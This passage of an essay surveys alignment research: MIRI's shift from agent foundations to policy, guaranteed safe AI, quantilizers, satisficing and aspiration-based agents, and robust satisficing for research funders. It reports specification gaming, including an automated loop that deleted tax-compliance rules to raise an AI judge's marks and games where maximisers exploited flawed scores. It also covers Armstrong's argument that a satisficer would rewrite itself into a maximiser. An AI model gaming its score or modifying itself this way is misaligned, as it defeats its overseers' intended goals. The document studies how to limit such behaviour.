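Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth when almost nobody else did. Open Philanthropy later increased its support after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.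 Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably back such work without expecting it to succeed, as long as it doesn't put most of its money there.

By 2023, critics were arguing more bluntly that alignment is a machine learning problem, so abstract work on decision theory can't solve it without work on real models. Almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks that theory explained later or not at all, and progress in alignment probably will too. This is a sensible starting assumption, but deep learning research has mostly made systems more capable, where failures are visible and researchers can try again. MIRI was concerned about failures that stay hidden in testing or that nobody can undo.

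MIRI defended itself by saying that it aimed to become less confused. Its newer research used more software and experiments, but Soares, who led MIRI, described it as tackling the same sort of problem from new angles. He added that people who weren't excited by the earlier theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the agent foundations team had been an obvious success at the time and its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Such influence has some value, but people can adopt a field's vocabulary without getting closer to a safe system.

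### Why MIRI stopped putting research first

In 2020, MIRI said that the engineering-heavy programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". It was not referring to agent foundations, so its retreat was not an admission that theory had failed. It then spent two years looking for better plans and gave smaller-scale support to both lines of research.

By 2024, MIRI's main complaint was that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster (MIRI, 2024). In late 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. GPT-4's capabilities had surprised some of them, and policymakers had been more willing to listen than they expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority and said it had become relatively more hopeful that governments would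 agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Agent foundations had lost its main institutional home while its share of the field's papers was shrinking.

MIRI didn't conclude that experiments would have worked better, so critics of formal research can't claim vindication. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or was assuming those difficulties away. Yudkowsky and Soares took the stronger view that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence.

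A dissenter from the decision argued in the update that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted MIRI to have more experimental staff and to use its experience with agent foundations to support safety standards.

The 46 years between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue are a problem for MIRI's argument. If theory has to come first and takes decades to become useful, it is a poor plan for people who expect powerful AI within ten years. An organisation that expected powerful AI in 50 years could have shared all of MIRI's technical views and still continued the research.

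### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that people run powerful AI only if it came with a proof that it met requirements written by humans. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a powerful AI that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a small program that people understand could check every step. If the proof contained a mistake or a trick, the checker would reject it. They also proposed using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

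*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

For the payments system, the world model might describe the company's orders, its suppliers, the bank's rules and how often people send forged invoices. The specification might cap the chance of paying a false or duplicate invoice at one in a million per decision. The verifier would have to show that the system stays within this limit if the world behaves as the model describes. If it couldn't, the company wouldn't let the system make payments, or would allow only those that passed a check.

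Guaranteed safe AI avoids much of what made MIRI's programme so difficult. A separate checker examines a particular claim about a particular system, so researchers don't need a theory of every possible agent, and the system doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The guarantee can also be probabilistic.

But the guarantee applies only as far as the world model is correct. Suppose the model is right in 99% of the situations the system meets, and in those situations the proof limits failure to one in a million decisions. In the other 1%, the proof says nothing, so the system could fail every time. The overall limit is:

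P(failure) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

With a proven failure rate of one in a million and 10,000 invoices a month, the company might have expected about one bad payment every eight years. Without further evidence, it can conclude only that there will be no more than about 100 a month. Lowering the proven rate to one in a billion would hardly help, because the overall limit would still be about 1%.

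The actual failure rate may be below this limit, because the system may do well in many situations that its model gets wrong. If tests showed that it fails at most once in 1,000 decisions in those situations, the overall limit would fall to about 11 in a million. The company would then be relying mainly on the tests, even though it had a proof. The 1% figure could also be too low, because a fraudster who discovers which invoices the model gets wrong will send more of them.

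### Objections to proof, and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI will not provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Proofs apply to systems of symbols that follow complete rules, such as software or mathematics, and biology and chemistry have no such set of rules. Even with good rules, a proof about a real event would need accurate data on the initial conditions, which often nobody can measure well enough.

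Proponents reply that a safety proof doesn't need a complete model of the world. Engineers often use conservative models, which cover everything that might happen without predicting what will. If the payments model allows for any invoice to be forged, engineers can still prove that no money leaves the account unless the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. This works as long as the assumptions cover the real danger, and here they wouldn't cover an employee who forges the delivery record. Adding more possibilities makes the proof more trustworthy but the system less useful, because if the model assumed that anyone might be lying about anything, the system could make no payments at all.

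Choosing a narrower specification can also help. For a machine that makes DNA to order, a proof could show that the software never starts making any sequence on a banned list. Proving that the machine never makes anything harmful would require specifying how every possible sequence could affect living things. The narrower proof is useful, particularly against hackers who try to get around the list, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't listed. Advertising it as a guarantee against biological weapons would therefore be claiming too much.

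Dickson also doubts that physical guarantees would be easy to pass from one person to another. Anyone can recheck a proof about software by running a checker. Relying on a proof about a machine also takes ongoing inspections to confirm that the machine matches its description and that nobody has altered it. Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is secure hardware that detects tampering and runs only programs with valid proofs. That would leave less to inspect, but somebody would still have to check how the factory makes the hardware and what the buyer connects it to.

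A system can also check for signs that its world model is wrong, and stop or hand over to a simpler system if it finds any. In the payments example, suppose a monitor catches 99% of the situations the model gets wrong and sends those invoices to a person who handles them safely. The overall limit then falls from about 1% to about 0.01%, or one bad payment a month. This seems to be the best reply to the worry about wrong models, although the 99% again comes from testing, not proof. Such monitoring counts as control, so a good version of guaranteed safe AI would combine formal specification with control.

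These replies make the proposal more plausible but also weaken the guarantee. Dickson's objections are strongest against the claim that proof is the only way to make very powerful AI safe, because a general-purpose system acts in too many situations for anyone to model them all well. The objections are much weaker against proofs for narrow systems in settings that engineers already understand.

### Cheaper proofs and Safeguarded AI

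The traditional objection to formal verification was its cost. In 2009, a team published a proof that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, met their specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, and few companies would have paid for that much work on so little code.

AI systems that write proofs have weakened this objection. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Later systems have gone much further. Tegmark and Omohundro look most far-sighted in their bet that AI would make proofs easy to produce. A computer can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it was honest, so people can use the proof without trusting the AI.

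AlphaProof also left part of the work to people, who translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before the system began. This is fairly easy for a mathematics problem, which already has a precise meaning, but much harder for a requirement such as "pay our bills properly". AI can help draft a formal version, but somebody has to read it and decide whether it matches what the company meant, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

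Even if the payments proof took an afternoon instead of 20 person-years, the world model would still be wrong in 1% of situations. Faster proofs would help indirectly, because the company could try dozens of specifications and world models and see which ones led to absurd results. They would also be very useful for ordinary software, where the rules are complete and many security failures come from plain bugs.

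The best-known attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning systems that could use them to produce verified results, and trials in real industries. AI would help experts build the models, and a "gatekeeper" would let another AI take an action only with a certificate that the action met the specification.

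Balancing an electricity grid is a suitable problem because engineers already have detailed models of power networks and can define many failures in numbers, such as a frequency too far from 50 hertz. If a gatekeeper let a grid run with less spare capacity and no loss of reliability, operators would have a commercial reason to adopt it. Such a result would be strong evidence for the approach in industries with good models, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a general assistant that answers emails, writes software and gives medical advice.

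### The complaint that alignment has too little proof

Some researchers think the field needs far more formal work. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) complains that much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, which makes the results hard to generalise or compare. For example, red-teaming a model can provide evidence that it is safe under the test conditions, but cannot prove that it will be safe elsewhere.

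Perrier wants alignment researchers to use control theory from engineering, and hopes it will complement AI control. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, so researchers can state where each safety measure acts and how it affects the others. For instance, poor training data might undermine a filter on the model's answers, even if the filter works well when tested alone.

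He distinguishes his preferred method, stochastic control, from proposals that rely purely on logical deduction. Stochastic control treats noise and uncertainty as part of the problem, so its guarantees are that a system will very probably stay within a limit. He thinks this is more practical for language models, which can give different answers to the same question.

Perrier's simplest example has two layers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and the parameters determine a safety score, with some random noise at each step. The aim is to keep the score near a target. To make the mathematics manageable, the example assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the parameters, with known weights. No one has a formula like that for whether a chatbot will help a fraudster. Perrier calls the example a toy model, but he still faces the same difficulty as guaranteed safe AI, because the guarantee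 is only as good as the model of the system.

Perrier's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment research concentrates on proof. Most of the methods he lists are forms of training, testing or interpretability, and he says that formal control theory is often only implicit in them or missing. He is arguing for a position, doesn't count anything, and has an obvious interest in finding a gap that control theory could fill. Still, critics who think the field does too much formal work need to explain why Perrier, who wants more of it, finds so little.

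## Agents that aim for good enough instead of the maximum

A wrong specification usually does more damage the harder a system works to satisfy it, even if the system provably meets it. Some researchers therefore want to build agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) that stop short of the highest score they can find.

### When maximising is dangerous

Maximising an imperfect score is sometimes harmless, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof of when. Let S(π) be the score of a plan π, and H(π) its real value to people on the same scale. Suppose that S and H never differ by more than ε for any available plan. If π_S is the plan with the highest score and π_H is the plan with the highest real value, then:

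H(π_H) ≤ S(π_H) + ε ≤ S(π_S) + ε ≤ H(π_S) + 2ε

Choosing the top-scoring plan therefore loses at most 2ε. If the payments company's score is within $500 of every plan's true value, the top-scoring plan is at most $1,000 worse than the best one.

The proof requires the error to be small for every available plan, but a company can check only some of them. It will mostly check ordinary plans, while a search for the highest score moves towards strange ones, where the error may be much larger. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible. Speed is a reasonable measure of walking for ordinary bodies, but these creatures grew large legs and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed.

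*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in office work. An automated loop kept rewriting an AI agent's instructions to improve its marks from an AI judge. Because of a data error, the judge treated the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as false alarms. In a single test, this error would have produced one wrong mark, but the loop deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's marks and made its work worse.

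These are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people or machines aim at it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four forms, from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the regressional form, the top score is partly luck, so the supplier with the best record last month is probably not quite that good. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. For example, paying invoices faster is an improvement, but not if they are paid so fast that nobody reads them. In the causal form, someone changes a measure that doesn't affect the goal, such as by hiding the complaints form to reduce complaints. In the adversarial form, somebody else exploits the measure, such as a fraudster who designs invoices to score well.

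Optimising less hard helps most with the extremal form. It does much less about fraudsters, because they supply the extreme cases themselves.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some misspecification is inevitable and that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. The uncertainty about where that point lies is a good reason to leave a margin of safety, but it also means nobody can know how large the margin should be.

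### Armstrong's objection to satisficing

In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and other organisms usually choose an option that meets some standard rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. A manager who needs a supplier, for example, might take the first one with fair prices and prompt delivery. Simon was describing behaviour, but satisficing can also be a design for an AI system or a rule for choosing between strategies.

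Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this design may be no safer. His satisficer is content once its expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, reaches a set level. Suppose it values each paperclip at one point and has a target of nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. Armstrong then compares a world that contains a maximiser with one that contains a satisficer:

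E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong sets aside cases where other agents punish maximisers.) A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could instead rewrite itself as a maximiser, which could follow the same plan or find a better one. Armstrong says this is the easier way to reach the target if the rewriting is simple.

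The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is good enough, but so is the original plan. The definition of a satisficer doesn't say how it chooses between acceptable options, so Armstrong's conclusion needs the extra assumption that it prefers the easier one. An agent that preferred to change as little as possible might never rewrite itself. But an agent with no rule for choosing could also pick something terrible. Armstrong later returned to the problem, and *Satisficer*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists four more of his posts from 2015, including "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

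In some cases, a satisficer's only acceptable option is to become a maximiser. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself. A satisficer that could commit to a whole plan before the toss wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would then make the same choices as a maximiser.

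A target for expected utility also permits absurd gambles. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it meets the target of nine even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. One fix is to cap utility at nine paperclips, so that a huge payoff can't make up for a likely failure. But the agent then maximises the capped utility, and it can always raise its expected score slightly by becoming more certain that it has nine paperclips. Armstrong worried that it would count them obsessively.

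### How a quantilizer works

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a more exact version of satisficing by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, who published it in 2016. Her quantilizer chooses at random among the better actions that a trusted source might take. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action. For the payments system, D(a) could be how often experienced clerks take action a in a given situation.
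2. Rank the actions by expected utility, using the imperfect score.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions have a combined probability of q under D.
4. Choose one of these actions at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

Step 4 makes each selected action 1/q times as likely as it was under D. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the probability that remains. So the quantilizer takes any action a with probability Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

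Now let c(a) be the real cost of an action that the score leaves out. Nobody needs to know this cost, but it must never be negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost of acting like the clerks. A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times theirs when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times theirs when q = 0.01, however badly the company wrote the score.

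Suppose the system has 1,000 possible actions, which the clerks would take equally often. One action would empty the company's account and lose $1 million, but it scores highest because it closes every open invoice at once. For simplicity, the scores run from 1 to 1,000 and the other actions have no hidden cost.

| Agent | Chance of the disaster | Expected hidden cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
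| Imitates the clerks (q = 1) | 0.1% | $1,000 | 500.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | $10,000 | 950.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | $100,000 | 995.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | $1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The maximiser always empties the account. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among the top 100 actions, so it empties the account 1% of the time. It scores 450 points more than the clerks for $9,000 of extra expected cost, or $20 a point. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds only 45 points, at $2,000 a point. In this example, mild optimisation gives most of the benefit with little of the danger, which is the best case for a quantilizer.

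Taylor's rule also answers Armstrong. A quantilizer has no special reason to build a maximiser, because doing so is useful only if the base distribution includes that action. If clerks would build a maximiser in one case in a million, a quantilizer that copies them with q = 0.1 will do so in at most one in 100,000. This answer is weaker for a system that copies software engineers, who run optimisation programs every day.

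*Explained simply quantilizers* presents Taylor's optimality proof as the most important part of her work. The proof shows that if people know only that the base distribution has a limited expected cost, no other rule gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bound is only useful if the base distribution is safe. If the clerks sometimes steal, their records will include theft, and a quantilizer may make it ten times as common. The records also cover only the actions the clerks took, so developers would need to train a model to estimate the rest, and its mistakes could put dangerous actions into the base distribution. If the clerks can already cause a catastrophe, limiting expected harm to ten times theirs is also a poor guarantee.

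The proof assumes that costs are never negative, and its bound can fail without this assumption. Suppose half of the clerks' actions have a hidden cost of $100 and the other half have a hidden benefit of $100. The clerks' average cost is zero, so a bound of ten times that average is also zero. But if the harmful actions all score higher than the beneficial ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose only harmful actions and lose $100 every time.

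Carey studied this problem more generally. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee when there is a known limit on how far the score can underestimate real performance. If there is a known limit only on how far it can overestimate performance, either plain imitation or plain maximising gives a better guarantee. If neither error has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to scores that leave out harms, such as a stock-trading score that ignores market crashes. It is a worse choice when the score also leaves out large benefits that the clerks provide.

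Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, the example system has a 1% chance of disaster in one decision and about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent decisions, compared with about 9.5% for the clerks. If the cost of each decision doesn't depend on the others, the system's total expected cost is still at most ten times the clerks', but the company may not be able to afford ten times the cost of a month of clerks' mistakes.

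The increase in risk is larger when several decisions combine to cause harm. Suppose a theft needs three unusual approvals in a row, and the clerks give each one once in 1,000 times, so they would complete the theft once in a billion attempts. If all three approvals score well, a quantilizer that makes each decision separately is ten times as likely to give each one, so it completes the theft once in a million attempts. The multiplier is 10 for one approval, 10³ for all three, and (1/q)ⁿ for n steps.

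The system could avoid this by choosing a whole month's plan at once from the top tenth of plans, which would bring the multiplier back to ten. But good and bad decisions mostly average out over a long plan. With 100 decisions scored as in the table, the clerks' plans average about 500 points per decision, and the top tenth average only about 551. A quantilizer that made each decision separately would average 950. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions whose costs are independent, and shows that a computer can work out the policy in a reasonable time. This helps with separate invoices, but it doesn't cover the three approvals.

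A quantilizer also loses the most performance on the tasks where people most want help from a very capable AI. If only one in a million of the designs that chemists might try would make a good battery, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will almost never choose a good one. Choosing one reliably requires a q of about one in a million, and the bound then allows up to a million times the expected harm of the chemists' own choices. Quantilizers are much more promising for doing ordinary work somewhat better than people do.

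### Tests in games and on language models

Carey compared quantilizers with maximisers and plain imitation in three simple games. Each game had a true measure of performance and a flawed score. In one, the player had to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing: 901 for a game about driving a car up a hill, 3,835 for the hopping game and 380 for video pinball.

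The maximisers gamed the score in all three games and performed badly by the true measure, while the quantilizers did better. But quantilizers also need to beat imitation, because imitation is simpler and avoids most of the gaming. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with larger values of q gained little. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was video pinball, the only game in which Taylor's guarantee applied. The quantilizers had learned only approximations of the right distribution, which may explain why the results didn't match the theory.

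Best-of-N sampling, already common in language models, is closely related to quantilizing. A model writes N answers, and a separate reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so its chance of being picked is at most N times its ordinary probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the example with 1,000 actions, it would choose the disaster about 1% of the time.

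*Explained simply quantilizers* also compares quantilizing with training on human feedback, which usually penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures an average difference between the trained and original models. It doesn't limit how much more likely any one answer can become, so Taylor's bound doesn't apply.

Best-of-N can still go wrong as N grows, particularly if the reward model is accurate only for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still selects the highest-scoring answer, but first subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the model's usual ones. An unusual answer is then chosen only if its original score is much higher than a normal answer's. This method uses more information than a quantilizer does, because it can treat a familiar good answer differently from an unusual one with the same score.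 But it depends on dangerous answers being detected as unusual, while Taylor's bound doesn't require anyone to identify them.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests satisficing more directly. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. For each new piece of text, it estimates how a finished answer from each of the model's most likely continuations would score on every quality. It gives more weight to harmlessness if the answer would otherwise miss the threshold, then picks a continuation.

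To test whether a threshold makes sense, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts. A reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers proposed −12 as a threshold. In the main comparison on the same safety dataset, SITAlign beat the best existing method for balancing several goals by 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful. In another test, with a threshold for humour, the improvement was about 10%.

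These results suggest that a model can be more helpful if it doesn't have to be as harmless as possible. They are weaker evidence that satisficing prevents reward hacking, because SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, and helpfulness scores can be wrong too. The threshold applies to the expected score, so individual answers can miss it. The 90% figure also comes from ordinary answers, and a search for helpful answers that just pass the threshold may find harmful ones more often. SITAlign answers prompts, so the tests don't show how a satisficing agent would behave over a long series of actions, which is the case Armstrong worries about.

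### Agents with a target range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that don't need to maximise anything. Each agent is given a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and has to keep the expected result within it. In the paper's shopping example, the agent should buy ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most €1 each on average. It has no reason to buy more fruit or to keep looking for the lowest price.

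Suppose the payments company wants its system to finish the week with between $40,000 and $60,000 in the bank. The method would work like this:

1. Using a model of the environment, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected final balance that it could still reach after each action. If it pays every supplier today, the range is $10,000 to $30,000. If it waits, the range is $50,000 to $90,000.
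2. It picks an action by any rule its designers like, including at random. If the target fits inside the range for that action, the agent can simply take it.
3. If the target doesn't fit, the agent moves it just far enough to fit, and pairs the action with one that misses on the other side. Here the target becomes $10,000 to $30,000 for paying today and $50,000 to $70,000 for waiting. The agent pays today with a probability of 25% and waits with a probability of 75%, which gives an average of $40,000 to $60,000.
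4. It acts, sees what happens and sets a new target. Suppose it waits, and a customer has a 50% chance of paying a bill. The reachable range is then $60,000 to $100,000 if the customer pays and $40,000 to $80,000 if not. The middle of the current target, $60,000, was a quarter of the way up the old range, so the agent aims a quarter of the way up the new one. Its target becomes $60,000 to $80,000 or $40,000 to $60,000, which again average $50,000 to $70,000.
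5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the week, narrowing the target if it no longer fits.

With several quantities, the ranges become shapes in several dimensions. These are slow to calculate exactly, so the agent approximates them with simpler shapes, such as triangles for two quantities. If the original target is achievable in the model, the method guarantees that the agent's expected result stays within that target.

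This guarantee applies only to the average over the agent's random choices. In step 3, the agent has a 25% chance of paying everyone and ending the week, on average, with no more than $30,000, which could leave the company unable to pay its staff. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that make the result vary less. Users can also limit probabilities, for example by allowing at most a 1% chance of an overdraft.

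Giving an aspiration an upper limit partly answers Armstrong. A paperclip agent that must make between eight and eleven paperclips can't hand the job to something that makes as many as possible, because that would produce far too many. It could still build a machine that goes to extremes to make sure it has made ten. Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in step 2 to add safety rules. One rule steers the agent away from situations where it could make the world very unpredictable by failing or by trying to cause disorder. Another favours behaviour close to a default, such as what people usually do. The researchers advise against maximising these safety measures too, and prefer to choose actions partly at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

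They published no test of whether such an agent avoids harm. Their numerical experiments used small random environments with two actions at each step, and measured the work needed to find the method's reference plans. This work seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. Early experiments with a single quantity also suggested that an agent could learn what it needs by trial and error. These results about the work required are encouraging, but as with guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee depends on an accurate model, in this case of a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation.

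### Holtman's neglected options

In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) complains that debate about alignment treats useful intelligence as nothing but reward maximisation. In Holtman's view, this leads people to ask for a perfect reward function, decide that nobody can write one and wait for more research. Holtman would rather add parts to the system around the maximiser, just as companies employ lawyers who can block a profitable but illegal plan.

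Holtman describes three neglected options. The first is an automated compliance officer, a program that removes illegal actions from the list before the system picks the most profitable one. Programmers could write its rules by hand with older AI techniques, which are unfashionable but easier to audit than neural networks. The second is to add pro-social terms to the reward, such as a penalty for deceiving customers. The third is to write a reward that is as correct as humanly possible. Holtman accepts that nobody can write a perfect one, but thinks researchers give up on this too early.

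Holtman's most unusual option is to give a system a deliberately incorrect model of the world. Suppose a company's AI learns which customers complain to the regulator, and treats the others badly because they are unlikely to cost it a fine. If its designers remove the regulator from its model, it can no longer use the risk of a fine to decide whom to mistreat. Holtman compares this to requiring a business owner to ignore a customer's sex, even if it predicts profit. But an AI that doesn't know about fines might treat every customer badly, so it would still need a rule or reward that made it treat them well.

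All three options can leave a maximiser in place, and it will exploit whatever they miss. If the compliance officer overlooks one illegal way to make money, the system will choose that method whenever it is the most profitable action left. A quantilizer would choose it less often, so quantilizers could work well with these options, although Holtman doesn't discuss quantilizers or satisficing.

Holtman blames the neglect partly on a division of labour, in which machine learning researchers build systems that can maximise any reward and leave somebody else to negotiate what the reward should be. He says that most technical experts he has tried to interest in that negotiation ignored or deflected him. This is one person's experience, and counting papers by topic can't easily test it. Such a count would put a compliance officer under control, as a safeguard, and most work on quantilizers or SITAlign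 under specification, alongside work on agents that maximise. To measure how much of the field assumes maximisation, somebody would have to sort the papers by how their agents choose actions.

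## Research strategies that hold up when forecasts are wrong

Funders of safety research rank programmes by forecasts that may be badly wrong. This resembles the problem that quantilizers address by limiting how hard a machine pursues a flawed score. A funder who expects AI systems to pursue aims nobody gave them will support different work from one who expects criminals to misuse obedient systems. Funders who don't trust their forecasts can use robust satisficing, which means choosing the programme that stays good enough over the widest range of forecast errors.

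### Ben-Haim's robustness function

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing as an alternative to maximising expected utility. The mathematics comes from info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim (2010), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, recommends for cases where the best models and data are highly uncertain. Let u be the unknown quantity, ũ the best estimate of it, and R(d, u) the result of option d. The set U(α, ũ) contains every value of u within an error of size α from the estimate, so it grows as α grows. If r is the lowest acceptable result, the robustness of option d is:

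α̂(d, r) = the largest α for which R(d, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ)

For example, if a company expects to sell 1,000 machines and breaks even at 700, sales can fall 300 short of the forecast before it loses money, so its robustness is 300 machines. Calculating this doesn't require knowing how wrong the forecast is or how likely any particular error is. A higher standard leaves less room for error. If the company needed the profit from 900 sales, its robustness would fall to 100. Ben-Haim accepts that somebody still has to judge how much robustness is enough.

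### Three programmes and three futures

Suppose a funder can support one of three research programmes. Programme A studies how to align systems much more capable than people. Programme B tests models for a wide range of faults. Programme C monitors AI in use and helps banks, hospitals and other institutions cope with failures and attacks. The funder considers three futures: misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, and slow change, in which AI spreads gradually and causes mostly familiar kinds of damage. The table gives invented scores for how much good each programme would do in each future. The expected values assume probabilities of 70% for misaligned AI, 20% for misuse and 10% for slow change.

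| Programme | Misaligned AI | Misuse | Slow change | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 64 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 40 | 41 |

A funder who trusts the probabilities chooses A. Now suppose the funder doesn't trust them and needs an expected result of at least 35. Let p be the probability of misaligned AI, and keep misuse twice as likely as slow change. The expected results are then:

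- A: 3.3 + 86.7p
- B: 20 + 40p
- C: 43.3 − 3.3p

A falls below 35 when p is less than about 0.37, and B when p is less than about 0.38, but C never falls below 35. The robust satisficer therefore chooses C, giving up 23 points of expected value to guard against a bad forecast. That is a large loss if the 70% forecast is roughly right. C has the higher expected value only if p is below about 0.44.

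The choice also depends heavily on the standard. C is the best choice at any standard up to 40. At 45 it fails even if the forecast is exactly right, while A meets the standard until p falls below about 0.48. Ben-Haim suggests taking the standard from something outside the calculation, such as a legal requirement or the need to break even. Safety research has no obvious equivalent, so a funder who already likes one programme could pick a standard that favours it.

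The scores are guesses too, and the funder may have overestimated them all by the same proportion. If the probabilities are right, A's scores could fall by 45% before its expected result dropped below 35, B's by 27% and C's by only 15%. C is the most robust choice if the probabilities are wrong but the least robust if the scores are too high, so a funder who is unsure of both can't simply call it the robust option.

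Splitting the money may be better than choosing one programme. If results rise in proportion to spending, dividing the budget equally between A and C scores 65, 22.5 and 25 in the three futures, which beats B in each. Giving 20% to A and 80% to C keeps the expected value above 35 however low p falls, and yields about 46 at the original forecast, compared with 41 for C alone. But a fifth of the budget might be too little to run A at all.

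*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for an AI system's own decisions. The system rejects policies whose simulated risks exceed set limits, then picks the remaining policy with the highest expected utility. A funder who did this with a minimum of 35 at every value of p would reject A and B and arrive at roughly the 20/80 split. But Duffey's simulations draw futures from a probability distribution, so using them still requires trusting that distribution.

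### Sniedovich's objection

Moshe Sniedovich began a campaign against info-gap decision theory in Australia in 2006. In his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls it "voodoo decision theory". He mainly objects that the method searches only around the starting estimate, which its users admit may be a wild guess. He compares this to hunting for treasure only around the centre of Melbourne when it could be anywhere in Australia.

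The problem is that the calculation stops at the first failure. Suppose a funder's best guess is that very powerful AI will arrive in ten years. One programme will help only if it arrives between six and fourteen years from now. Another has staff for the next twelve years, and one year after they leave, a permanent institute will take over, so it fails only if the AI arrives during that gap. The first programme has a robustness of four years and the second only two. Yet the first covers eight of the next 50 years and the second covers 49. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), Sniedovich gives a similar example, in which the theory ranks an option that misses the standard almost everywhere above one that meets it almost everywhere.

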